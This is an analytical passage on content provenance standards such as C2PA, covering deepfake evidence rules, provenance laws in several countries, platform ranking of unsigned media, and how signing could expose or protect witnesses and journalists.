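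The second step could be difficult to satisfy for unsigned recordings. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because the witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That concern justifies caution about someone who merely recognises a voice on a recording, but it is much less convincing when the witness filmed the soldiers in the square and still has the phone.

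Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge. They include missing metadata, the absence of the original file and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording, and argues that courts will come to depend on records that companies hold. Contradiction by an independent source should carry much more weight than missing metadata, because platforms strip metadata from genuine and fake videos alike.

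Evidence on the scale of the problem is thin. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. Only fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material had led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the reason emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

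In October the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and said watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Anderson also works on provenance with C2PA, as Brinsa notes, and so has a professional interest in that alternative.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output but offers without an expert, such as a facial recognition match. It would presumably also apply to a deepfake detector's score. The committee's May revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The committee held that version for further study instead of publishing it again for comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes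 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. For now, federal judges apply the existing rules.

### What a credential adds and what unsigned evidence loses

A Content Credential makes the early steps easier. It can immediately show that nobody has altered the signed data, that the file existed by a certain time and, if the owner allowed it, where the phone was. Hamilton and Okeowo's other case, the Rohingya Genocide Archive, shows how much work a signed location might save.

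In 2017, videos began to appear of Myanmar's military burning villages and driving out the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. WITNESS and the news site Rohingya Vision set up an archive to preserve such recordings and trained Rohingya people to catalogue them. These archivists knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were two different places, though an outsider might have taken one name for a misspelling of the other. But the army had razed some villages and built military bases on the land, and Google Maps used the government's names instead of the Rohingya ones. Even some archivists born in these villages couldn't find them on a digital map, so people who remembered where the villages had stood had to travel there and send back coordinates.

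With signed coordinates, they might have avoided some of those journeys. But if the military had obtained the file, it would have learned where a witness had stood. Someone would still have had to connect the coordinates to a village that no longer existed and explain what had happened to it.

Unsigned evidence can still be true and useful, but it takes longer to defend and needs more outside help. CNN's investigation appeared 29 days after the Lekki shooting. Many activists felt vindicated, but Hamilton and Okeowo see it as a problem that so much depended on a wealthy foreign news organisation. Rinu Oduala, one of the activists, regretted not building stronger ties with international fact-checkers beforehand. Meanwhile, the authorities used laws against money laundering and terrorism to freeze the bank accounts of nineteen protesters.

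A signature on the livestream might have shortened the argument over whether the footage was genuine, but it would not have given the activists the casings, contacts or money they needed to investigate. Hamilton and Okeowo conclude that communities mostly need basic skills, such as reverse image searching, rather than advanced tools. Some communities told them that AI-generated reconstructions of an event made people more sceptical.

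### How newsrooms use provenance

Professional newsrooms have more resources but also struggle to keep a signature attached from the camera to the viewer. Broadcasters compared their progress at the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on October 13, 2026. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, Kodera (小寺, 2026) reports that broadcasters are receiving a growing number of signed photographs and that the system works in practice for still images.

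Content credentials are harder to use for video. Kodera writes that Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support, the PXW-Z300, in 2025 and has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless and Cinema Line cameras, but broadcasters can't shoot all their news on these models. Adobe Premiere can preserve the credential during editing, but the specialist programs many news desks use cannot. The servers and encoders that handle the video afterwards also need C2PA support. If each of five stages kept the credential on 90% of files, only 59% of files would still have it at the end, and a single incompatible stage would reduce that to zero. Kodera's advice to broadcasters therefore includes measuring how many credentials survive, checking what their content management systems retain, and requiring C2PA support when they buy equipment.

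The summit also considered Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced AI disinformation throughout the war. Its situation illustrates a change Kodera sees in the purpose of C2PA. People first hoped that signatures would help expose fakes, but generated video has become so hard to recognise by eye that the task is now to sign what is real. A signature could let viewers check whether a report under the broadcaster's logo came from its newsroom, but it could not by itself confirm a clip that a resident filmed and sent in.

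The newsroom with the phone video is in the same position. If its journalists conclude that the shooting happened, they can publish the video under the newsroom's own signature so that readers can confirm who released that version. The journalists will also need to explain why they reached that conclusion, including where the square is, who else filmed and what the hospitals recorded, and say which points remain uncertain.

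## How provenance rules can suppress unsigned media

The newsroom has published the phone video under its own signature, but the person who filmed it may also have posted the unsigned original from an ordinary account. Whether anyone sees that copy depends on how platforms and officials treat unsigned media. A government could suppress the video without proving it fake by requiring signatures on footage of unrest, controlling who gets to sign, and treating all other footage as false.

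Photographers can still choose whether to sign, so a government would need to take several steps to suppress unsigned media. Most of these steps have a precedent, usually under rules unrelated to provenance. There seems to be no documented case of a government taking all of them with Content Credentials.

| Step | Documented | Lawful somewhere | Only feared so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing becomes expected | Researchers have urged photo agencies to require credentials | California will require new cameras to offer them from 2028 | Audiences and courts reject whatever is unsigned |
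| Signing requires an approved device or certificate | C2PA's specification has required signers to have a certificate from a listed authority since 2024 | No law is needed, because C2PA sets the rule | A state decides who is on the list |
| The certificate is tied to a person | Some software can attach a creator's name to a file | China requires real identities for online accounts | A law requires a name in every credential |
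| Unsigned media count as false | Officials dismiss genuine footage that has no signature | Chinese platforms may label unmarked media as suspected AI output | Platforms bury everything unsigned, or officials ban it |
| The publisher is silenced or traced | Governments do both by other means | Tanzania's licensing rules drove bloggers offline | A Content Credential leads the police to a witness |

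C2PA warns in its guidance on harms that its privacy features don't rule out misuse by "potentially state actors" for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches". C2PA (2024) also rated dozens of possible harms for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. It gave a high rating on all five to an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, which would discredit legitimate sources. It rated laws that use the system to enforce journalists' identity moderate on likelihood and high on the other four. These ratings are a C2PA task force's judgments, not measurements, but C2PA promotes the standard and so has little reason to exaggerate its dangers.

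### How a choice becomes an expectation

The most thorough early account of this problem is WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* ("ticks" are checkmarks), published in December 2019, before C2PA existed. WITNESS supported the technology and had helped release an app in 2013 that signed pictures at the moment of capture. For the report, it interviewed 21 people who were building, studying or using such apps, and described 14 dilemmas that would arise if everyone adopted the technology.

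The companies told WITNESS that they wanted to give users the option of adding evidence and didn't want people to distrust unsigned media. But companies can't control what regulators, courts and audiences expect once signing is common. WITNESS quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci: "We need to make sure verification is a choice, not an obligation." WITNESS feared a "ratchet effect", in which each wave of adoption raises the standard of proof for people who can't meet it.

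Signing tools can raise the standard for video evidence on only one side of a dispute. Amber Authenticate, one of the tools in the study, worked mainly with American law enforcement to build signing into police body cameras. If an officer with one of these cameras and a protester film the same arrest, only the officer's video has a cryptographic record, so it is easier to defend even though both may be accurate.

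Newsrooms could also create the expectation that media be signed, even if no law mentions signatures. If a regulator fines outlets that publish fakes, the safest policy for a small newsroom with no forensic staff is to refuse unsigned video from strangers. WITNESS expected fines, insurance and technical costs to push smaller outlets out of the market. C2PA foresees similar pressure in court, where judges and jurors who get used to signed recordings may more often ask witnesses to authenticate unsigned ones. Daniel Capra's proposed list of grounds for challenging a recording in US courts already includes missing metadata.

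The same technology has helped people with little power, which is why WITNESS didn't oppose it. When Twitter users accused Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria, of lying about his location, he used Truepic, a signing app, to record an appeal to Donald Trump for international observers in Idlib. Al Jazeera broadcast it. In September 2018 a military tribunal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity after investigators used another app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, to show that their footage was unaltered. In both cases the signature was extra evidence that nobody had to provide in order to be heard.

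### Who would be left without a signature

A rule that favours signed media disadvantages anyone who can't sign theirs, including many people with pirated software or older devices. C2PA rated the exclusion of people with older devices high on all five of its scales.

Much of this exclusion follows from good security. A signature is reliable only if the device can show that nobody has tampered with its software. A jailbroken or rooted phone can't show this, because its owner has removed the maker's restrictions, perhaps to install a local-language keyboard or a privacy tool. It might be running a program that fakes its GPS position. WITNESS argued that people with such phones shouldn't be dismissed automatically, but a signing system can't simply treat their phones as secure. Secure enclaves, which Young and colleagues recommend, would make signatures from new cameras more reliable but leave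 more of the world's existing cameras below the standard.

The apps that WITNESS studied also needed a newer phone with GPS, an internet connection and a verifiable operating system to work fully. Most were available only in English, and many capped videos at between 20 seconds and 15 minutes. Phones whose built-in camera app signs media, such as the Pixel 10, remove several of these problems for people who can afford one.

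Other people own a suitable phone but have good reasons not to sign. Human rights advocates in Yemen used Tella, an app that hides and encrypts recordings, but switched off its metadata because they were afraid it would identify them. Tella's developers also turned off a feature that added metadata to pictures from the phone's ordinary camera app. It helped users who forgot to open Tella, but it left the metadata unencrypted for anyone who seized the phone. Even having a signing app can be dangerous at a checkpoint, because it suggests that the owner meant to collect evidence. Built-in signing reduces this last danger because every phone of that model has it, whatever the owner intends.

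Small outlets may also find it harder to sign their media. Before version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, in January 2024, a tool could sign on behalf of a person or organisation, and the signer didn't need to be on a trust list. Now only hardware and software can sign, and they need a certificate that traces back to the list. A village radio station can use somebody else's approved product or try to get its own approved, and C2PA concedes that this "may add barriers" for smaller organisations. The World Privacy Forum found in mid-2025 that C2PA had not published the criteria for its trust list or the names of the people applying them, although it had just opened its conformance programme. The Forum also noted that Sony planned to offer signing on some cameras only to selected media outlets. Sony has since opened its system to individual photographers.

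An outlet that signs with an unlisted certificate can look less trustworthy than one that doesn't sign at all. The World Privacy Forum cites a researcher who used signed media on an election observation mission. The researcher warned that a notice of "unknown" origin, triggered by an unlisted certificate, would confuse viewers and make them distrustful. Viewers would have seen this notice even though the observers were more open about their pictures than most people are. C2PA calls the wider risk a "two tier trust system" that separates large media from small outlets and citizen journalists, and rates it high on every scale.

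Some media will never have a signature, whatever C2PA does. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) points to the huge stock of recordings made before these tools existed and to open-source AI tools that can bypass any marking rule. Some people use those AI tools to make fakes, so unsigned media will always include forgeries alongside old footage and footage from people who are poor or frightened.

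### When a credential leads to a person

An unsigned video can keep its maker anonymous. If a witness has to sign a video to be believed, the government will want to know what the signature reveals about the witness.

C2PA has tried to keep people's names out of its core standard. Early versions let a manifest state who had made a picture. Version 2.0 removed those assertions, and a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the work on identity. CAWG's extension lets a person or organisation attach an identity to a file, and it can connect to private or government identity systems. Many photographers want this because it helps them get credit and payment. The extension is optional, but C2PA doesn't prohibit governments or platforms from requiring it.

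*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS launched in Geneva on July 8, 2026, examines what could follow. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the work, which presents seven fictional scenarios and traces harm to misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and faulty implementation. A technical research paper supports the findings, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. Jacobo Castellanos, the lead author, still calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

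Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios at length. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because foreign distributors require it. During installation, the filmmaker enters a name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every exported file through CAWG's extension, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel written for specialists. The filmmaker later records a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains the filmmaker's name.

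Nobody in this story intends any surveillance, and the filmmaker never uses AI. The harm comes from a contract that made signing necessary and from a default setting. In another scenario, a government passes an "anti-disinformation" law that requires provenance data, then uses the data to find a reporter who has exposed official wrongdoing. WITNESS points out that a state could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry valid credentials, without any change to C2PA's specification. It thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who mandates credentials without knowing what other information they can carry.

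Removing names doesn't always hide the source of a file. In a worst-case scenario, a human rights organisation strips every personal detail from footage of war crimes, but the file still shows which tool signed it. The organisation uses the same tool to sign work it publishes under its own name from safer countries, so anyone can find the connection in its public archive. If 40,000 people use the tool worldwide but only three organisations use it in the conflict zone, the signature reduces a hostile government's list of suspects to three. Knowing which of them had staff nearby may reduce it to one.

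A government could also combine many individually harmless records. One photograph with a district and a date doesn't identify an activist, but fifty such photographs may show where the activist lives and works. Viewers are exposed too, because some validators contact an outside server, which can record who checked which file, when and from where. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, describes a scenario in which somebody is refused a job for having verified content that the government disliked.

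All of these people are fictional, and WITNESS doesn't report that any state has traced a journalist in this way. The technical parts are better supported, since the identity extension exists, validators do contact servers, and C2PA admits that redacted information may still be recoverable from an earlier manifest in a store. Some products, such as the Pixel 10 with its single-use keys, already protect against part of the danger. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a news agency that wants to vouch for a photographer without being able to identify them, because a government could compel the agency to reveal a name it knew.

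Many colour laser printers already add a pattern of yellow dots, too small for a reader to see, that identifies the machine that printed the page. WITNESS's 2019 study cites the case of Reality Winner, whom US authorities arrested in 2017 for leaking a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and names the dots on the report as one clue. Court papers emphasised a log of who had printed the report, so the dots may not have been decisive. WITNESS also notes that social platforms keep the metadata they strip from public copies, and that courts have requested it. Police may therefore be able to identify a witness from a credential that the platform has removed from the public copy.

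### From registration to silence

States that want to silence publishers have usually found it simpler to license them than to examine their files. WITNESS cites Tanzania, where regulations that took effect in 2018 required bloggers and social media journalists with enough followers to register with the government and pay roughly two million shillings, then about $900. The rules also banned content that was indecent, annoying or likely to cause public disorder. Many people who couldn't afford the fee stopped publishing.

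Tanzania's rules didn't mention provenance, but a signing requirement could have the same effect. The state would list the approved certificates, charge for them or tie them to a press card, and fine platforms that carried unsigned news. It wouldn't need to judge any particular video. The person who filmed the soldiers could apply for a certificate and identify themselves to the government, or post without one and break the law. WITNESS describes a milder version on platforms, where people who criticise the powerful would have to choose between visibility and safety.

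A signing rule would also be easier to defend in public than a licensing rule. A minister can present it as protection against deepfakes, which voters have good reason to fear, and point out that democracies promote the same standard. Techdirt makes a similar point about identity checks, which are harder to oppose when presented as a measure against disinformation. Companies might leave the country rather than comply, but WITNESS warns that this would also take away a channel that independent observers depend on.

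### What the law requires

The laws now in force mostly regulate AI output rather than require signatures on camera footage. They differ in how much they require platforms to infer from the presence or absence of a mark. The entries for China, India and South Korea describe the rules as adopted, and later amendments or guidance may have changed details.

| | Must AI output carry a mark? | Must cameras offer marks? | Must platforms keep or show marks? | Does the law penalise a genuine recording for lacking one? |
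|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, since August 2, 2026, and since December 2 for older systems | No | Not under the AI Act | No |
| California | Yes, since August 2, 2026, for large AI providers | From 2028 | From January 2027, for large platforms | No |
| China | Yes, since September 1, 2025 | No | Yes | No, but platforms may label it as suspected AI output |
| India | Yes, since February 20, 2026 | No | Yes | No, but platforms face liability for AI content they fail to label |
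| South Korea | Yes, since January 22, 2026 | No | Not under the AI Basic Act | No |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It took effect on August 2, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that a later amendment gave providers of existing generative systems until December 2 to mark their output, but left the other transparency duties on their original date. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm COBALT notes that content from before August needs no mark, though the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

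These rules do not require a witness in the EU to sign any media. Article 50 also exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes, so police may sometimes lawfully produce unmarked AI media.

California goes furthest on cameras. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must keep standard provenance data where technically feasible and let users see it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let owners add a mark giving the manufacturer, the device and the time, but not necessarily the owner's name. The mark will be on by default, though owners can switch it off. Because California is such a large market, this default could bring signing to phones everywhere. People could then come to see unsigned media as deliberately unsigned,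 even though no Californian law will treat it that way.

China's labelling measures require the most of platforms. AI companies must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must read the metadata and tell viewers when it shows that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata has no such record but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither a record nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it may label the content as suspected AI output.

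That last category comes closest to penalising an unsigned recording. It applies only when the mark is missing and the platform also claims to have found traces of AI. But detectors make mistakes, and a platform that depends on the government's goodwill has a strong incentive to report traces in a video of soldiers shooting protesters. The uploader has no capture credential to offer as evidence against that claim. Chinese platforms must also know their users' real identities, so the state can find the uploader even if the file contains no identifying information.

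India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Tools that create synthetic media must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The largest social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. The amendment also cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order to three hours. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic media through can lose its legal protection, but it risks much less by wrongly labelling or removing a genuine video. Platforms therefore have a reason to treat doubtful footage as fake, although the law doesn't require this.

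South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI businesses to tell users when generative AI has produced something and to put a clear notice on output that people could mistake for reality. The government promised at least a year without fines. These duties apply to businesses that provide AI, not to a passer-by recording on a phone, so the Act affects unsigned recordings the least of these five systems.

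In all five places, a person can still lawfully post a genuine, unsigned video, so censorship is a fear about where these rules could lead. Techdirt argues that the EU's rule is already a step in that direction, because requiring AI output to be marked spreads software that can also attach personal data to ordinary photographs. WITNESS helped draft the EU's voluntary code of practice and generally supports AI transparency, so its warning isn't an argument against marking AI output. The risk comes from defaults, and from governments that copy the European rule without having courts like Europe's.

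### Would ranking unsigned media lower slow the fakes?

Platforms could disadvantage unsigned media without any law, and there is a serious case for doing so. Paquin expects wider adoption to let platforms "surface trusted content more prominently". A fake video of a massacre can cause a riot within an afternoon, while CNN's investigation of the Lekki shooting took 29 days. No platform can investigate every video, but software can check a signature in well under a second. Unsigned videos would rank lower, but anyone with the link could still watch them. If signed posts reached more people, camera makers and publishers would have a stronger reason to sign.

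There seems to be no published test of whether such ranking slows fakes, but a simple model shows what to expect. Suppose a platform gives each unsigned post a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight of a signed one, and users spend the same total time on the platform as before. If a share $s$ of all posts is signed, the attention that each unsigned post receives is multiplied by

$$\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda(1-s)} .$$

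In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are fakes, all of them unsigned, and the platform halves the weight of unsigned posts.

| Genuine posts with a signature | Attention each fake loses | Attention each unsigned genuine post loses | Unsigned genuine posts per 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 855 |
| 60% | 35% | 35% | 360 |
| 95% | 46% | 46% | 45 |

At today's low rates of signing, the policy has almost no effect, because nearly all posts are unsigned and are demoted equally. It starts to slow fakes only when most honest people sign, and by then it slows unsigned posts from the remaining honest people just as much. The two middle columns are always equal because the platform can't tell an unsigned fake from an unsigned recording of a real event. Promoting signed posts is no gentler, because doubling their weight has exactly the same effect as halving the weight of unsigned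 posts.

Let $h$ be the harm avoided when one viewer misses a fake, and $v$ the value lost when one viewer misses a genuine unsigned post. If we ignore any benefit from extra views of signed posts, the policy does more good than harm only if $h/v$ is greater than the number of genuine unsigned posts per fake. There are 8.55 such posts per fake when 5% of genuine posts are signed, and 0.45 when 95% are.

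For the average post, $h$ is far larger than $v$, as supporters could point out, since a fake massacre can get people killed and most unsigned posts are holiday pictures. But an average value for $v$ hides the posts that matter most. A video of a real massacre may benefit the public more than any fake harms it, and the person who filmed it is unusually likely to have an old phone or a reason to stay anonymous.

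The overall error rate also doesn't show whose posts are affected. Suppose half of the 900 genuine posts come from established outlets, which sign 90% of theirs, and half from bystanders, who sign 2%. The outlets then have 45 unsigned posts and the bystanders 441, so bystanders' posts account for 91% of the platform's errors. If the outlets then sign everything, the total falls from 486 errors to 441, and the overall error rate improves even though the number of errors affecting bystanders hasn't changed.

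Forgers would also adapt by using signing cameras to photograph screens or film actors, which would give their fakes valid signatures and the higher rank. When 60% of genuine posts are signed, a signed fake would receive 30% more attention than without the policy. A government with a studio could afford to stage such a fake more easily than a student with an old phone could afford a new one that signs.

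WITNESS warned in 2019 that feeds built on authentication would push down people who opted out and narrow the range of accounts the public sees. C2PA's own assessment finds a moderate likelihood that creators will have to sign their media to get a better ranking. It also notes that people may have no way to appeal when an automated system misreads a credential.

Ranking by signature is easier to justify where almost everyone can sign safely. A platform could reasonably require signatures from companies that buy political advertisements, because they are already identified and can afford the equipment. It could also hold back an unsigned clip attributed to a broadcaster that signs everything it publishes. Briefly delaying any unsigned video that suddenly reaches millions would affect far fewer people than a permanent penalty, and would give fact-checkers some time. But delaying a true report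 by even a few hours can do harm. If soldiers are still firing in a city square, people nearby need to see the video before they set out.

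## Design limits that guard against censorship

To suppress a phone video through a signing rule, a government would need signing to be compulsory, traceable and decisive. Designers of provenance systems can make this harder by keeping signing voluntary, leaving names out, and letting people delete sensitive details and challenge the trust list. They can also decline to give a verdict on truth, describe a missing mark neutrally, and keep provenance checks out of takedown decisions. Each limit has drawbacks, which sometimes fall on the witnesses who most need protection.

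### No verdict on truth

If validators displayed "true" or "false", anyone who gained control of them could certify their own version of events as true. C2PA therefore limits validators to questions a computer can settle, such as whether the hash matches. Adobe Research describes a similar policy. Its scientists build tools that show where an image came from, how it has changed and whether anyone can independently verify that history, rather than tools that label images "real".

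Provenance data doesn't establish whether a picture shows soldiers or actors, so a reader who wants to know has to ask someone else. That could be a fact-checker with good evidence or a ministry spokesperson with none. Short labels also obscure this limit, because "captured with a camera" sounds like confirmation that the scene is real to anyone who hasn't thought about staging. "Unchanged since a Pixel 10 signed it" is clumsier but harder to misread.

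### Voluntary use

Keeping signing voluntary protects people who can't sign safely. Apple's Reference mode is opt-in. C2PA also wants its tools to let creators opt in, but the World Privacy Forum warns that the companies building those tools could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

Hany Farid, a longtime expert on deepfakes, predicts in Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that Reference Image will take time to spread because people need new hardware and must opt in to the mode. Opting in is hardest for the people whose pictures matter most. Someone who raises a phone as soldiers open fire is unlikely to change the camera mode first, whereas professional photographers and hoaxers can prepare.

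Signing by default, with an off switch, would cover more of these sudden moments. But a frightened person would have to know about the switch to use it. Signing by default is therefore reasonable for data that can't identify anyone, but names and locations should be left out unless the owner adds them.

A voluntary system can also become compulsory in practice. Paquin compares the likely shift in trust towards signed files with the web's move to encrypted sites. No general law forced website owners to encrypt, but browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. By then, owners could get a free certificate in minutes. The person who filmed the soldiers has no similar remedy, because they cannot film the shooting again with a newer phone.

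### No required identity

C2PA moved names out of its core standard and into an optional extension, so that a photographer can use a credential without it having to identify them to the police. However, viewers can't judge an anonymous signature by the signer's reputation, and an investigator who finds one on a staged picture has nobody to question.

Leaving out the name is also not enough, because a certificate is itself an identifier. C2PA accepts only X.509 certificates, the type websites use, for signing manifests, and each has a serial number and a public key. A viewer who finds the same certificate on two files can tell that both came from one signer, and the authority that issued it can recognise it anywhere. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, compares four ways to reduce this exposure.

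| Method | Can viewers link two files by one signer? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate or credential? | Does C2PA's current specification support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS credential | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Only the first signature; current validators can't process the anonymised file |

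A signer can create a pseudonymous certificate without help from any authority and publish it, for example on a website. Viewers can then check that whoever controls the site signed the picture. This suits an artist like Banksy, who wants recognition without a public identity. It is a poor fit for a witness, because no outside body vouches for the certificate and each new picture signed under the same pseudonym adds evidence that could reveal who the witness is.

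One-use certificates, which Google adopted for the Pixel 10, stop viewers from linking a photographer's pictures by their certificates. The issuer could still recognise each certificate, so the photographer's safety depends on what records the issuer keeps and which governments can demand them.

In BBS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, an authority signs several facts about a person together, such as a name, an employer and membership of a news agency's network. For each photograph, the person's device derives a new proof that reveals only the chosen fact and is tied to that file. Each proof uses new randomness, so two proofs look unrelated even to the authority that signed the facts.

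Anonymous group membership lets viewers learn that one of an agency's photographers signed a picture, and even the agency can't tell which one. But if a member signs a staged scene, the agency can't find out who did it. The protection is also weak if only two of the agency's photographers were in the city where the picture was taken.

C2PA would have to change its specification to support BBS signatures. Attaching a BBS credential as an extra statement about identity wouldn't stop manifests from being linked to each other, because each manifest would still need an ordinary, linkable signature.

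A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the camera signs the photograph in the usual way. A program then replaces the signature and certificate with a proof. If $h$ is the hash of the signed data, $\sigma$ the camera's signature, $c$ its certificate and $L$ a set of trusted authorities, the program proves that it knows some $\sigma$ and $c$ for which

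$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_c,h,\sigma)=1,\qquad \mathrm{issuer}(c)\in L,\qquad c\text{ was valid at time }t .$$

Here $pk_c$ is the public key in the certificate and $t$ is the time of anonymisation. A viewer learns $h$, $L$ and $t$, but not $\sigma$ or $c$, so the viewer cannot tell which camera signed.

Paquin considers this approach very promising because cameras and certificate authorities would not have to change. A newsroom could receive a signed video from a confidential source and publish an anonymised version that still proves nobody had altered it. But it would still hold the original and have to protect it from a police search. Paquin has built prototypes of both the BBS and zero-knowledge methods. Both methods hide only the signer, so a voice on the recording or a view from a recognisable window could still identify the source.

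### Apple's shared signature

In a technical post, Apple criticises C2PA-based systems because they can tie a picture to a device or a person. Apple signs every Reference Image with the same signature and states that an outside observer can't tell whether any two images came from the same device. Schneier wrote that the system can verify that several images came from one iPhone, but a reader of his blog pointed out that this contradicts Apple's statement. Gregory credits Apple for preventing images from being linked to one another, and for not relying on location data to verify a picture. A photographer can hide among everyone who uses the mode, a far larger group than one agency's staff.

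This protection starts only when the phone's owner develops the negative. Another reader of Schneier's blog quotes Apple's warning that a Reference mode photo shared before then may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. If a witness zooms in on the soldiers to keep a friend out of the picture, but sends the file before developing it, the file could identify the phone and show the friend.

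The design also puts one company, Apple, in control. Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture. A government that obtained this record could use a published picture's identifier to find the sensor, which Apple can match to a phone. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

Revocation could also invalidate genuine evidence. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked what would stop someone from compromising a journalist's phone to invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple designed revocation to deal with fraud, but a mistake or a court order could have the same effect, and the journalist couldn't ask another company to sign the pictures instead. C2PA, by contrast, has several certificate authorities. But Apple's central control means its devices can all apply the same revocation list, whereas C2PA validators disagreed about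 the forged Nikon picture.

Apple also decides where people can use the feature. Apple (2026) attributed its absence from China at launch to unspecified "regulatory requirements", but gave no reason for withholding capture in the European Union. The cheapest phone with the feature costs $1,199 in the United States. A newsroom that required Reference Images would therefore exclude photographers in China and many poorer people elsewhere.

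### Redaction and the location problem

Redaction lets someone remove a dangerous detail, such as the location of the window a witness filmed from, without discarding the whole record. In C2PA's format, the camera signs a list of hashes of the assertions. A program can delete one assertion and leave its hash on the list, so the camera's signature remains valid. The next manifest records the deletion.

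The World Privacy Forum notes that some kinds of assertion can't be redacted. Redacting a location leaves its hash behind, which may reveal the location to someone who can guess the possibilities. If the witness must have stood in one of 10,000 known places, a computer can hash all 10,000 in a moment and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the location before hashing it, and deleting both during redaction, prevents this.

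Redaction also removes evidence. A frightened witness can use it to delete a location, but so can hoaxers, like the makers of the Syrian hero boy film, when the location would expose the hoax.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro avoids formal redaction by leaving the location unprotected, which also lets attackers falsify it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* recommends additional signatures instead. In one version, the camera would sign twice, once for the picture with its location and once for the picture alone. To hide the location, the owner would delete it together with the first signature. An attacker could also remove the location but couldn't substitute another, provided that validators refused to display any location without a valid signature. The second signature would make the file slightly larger, but preventing false locations is worth it.

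### Revocation and the reader's privacy

C2PA made revocation checks optional partly to protect privacy. In the one method it allows, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, a validator sends an online service a request about a particular certificate, which also reveals the sender's network address. If every picture has its own certificate, as on the Pixel 10, the request identifies the picture someone is viewing. A government with access to these requests could list the people who had checked a banned photograph.

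To stop forgers from exploiting skipped revocation checks, Golaszewski's team would require every validator to perform them and would allow downloadable revocation lists. A device would search the list privately, as Apple's devices already do, so the authority would learn only that the device had downloaded it. C2PA was right to worry about readers' privacy, but it gave up more security than it needed to.

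Revocation lists are hard to use when every picture has its own certificate. Suppose a flaw affects a million phones that have each signed 2,000 pictures. Listing every certificate would take two billion entries, or 32 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The issuer could instead revoke one certificate higher in the chain, but that would also discredit genuine pictures from phones without the flaw. To revoke only the affected phones' certificates, the issuer would need a record of which certificates each phone had received, and a hostile government might demand that record.

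Stronger anonymity makes it harder to withdraw pictures. If a zero-knowledge proof hides a camera's certificate, a validator can't check it against a list of revoked certificates. The proof could show that the certificate wasn't on the list when the proof was made. But if researchers discovered a month later that someone had stolen the camera's key, nobody could tell which of the anonymised pictures to withdraw. Apple can withdraw every picture from a faulty sensor because it keeps a record that connects them.

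More elaborate cryptography might ease the choice between keeping a signer untraceable and letting others withdraw the signature later, but no design here avoids it. For someone who could be killed over a video, being untraceable matters more. An editor who receives a file with an untraceable signature should give that signature less weight and look harder for other evidence.

### Trust lists that outsiders can challenge

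Whoever controls a trust list can make a signer look unreliable without examining any of the signer's pictures. An open list would have published criteria, named decision-makers and written reasons for each refusal or removal, and would let applicants appeal to someone independent. C2PA has made part of this possible. Young and colleagues report that its conformance programme keeps a public registry of approved products and certificate authorities, so outsiders can see who is on the list. The registry alone doesn't give them a way to contest a decision.

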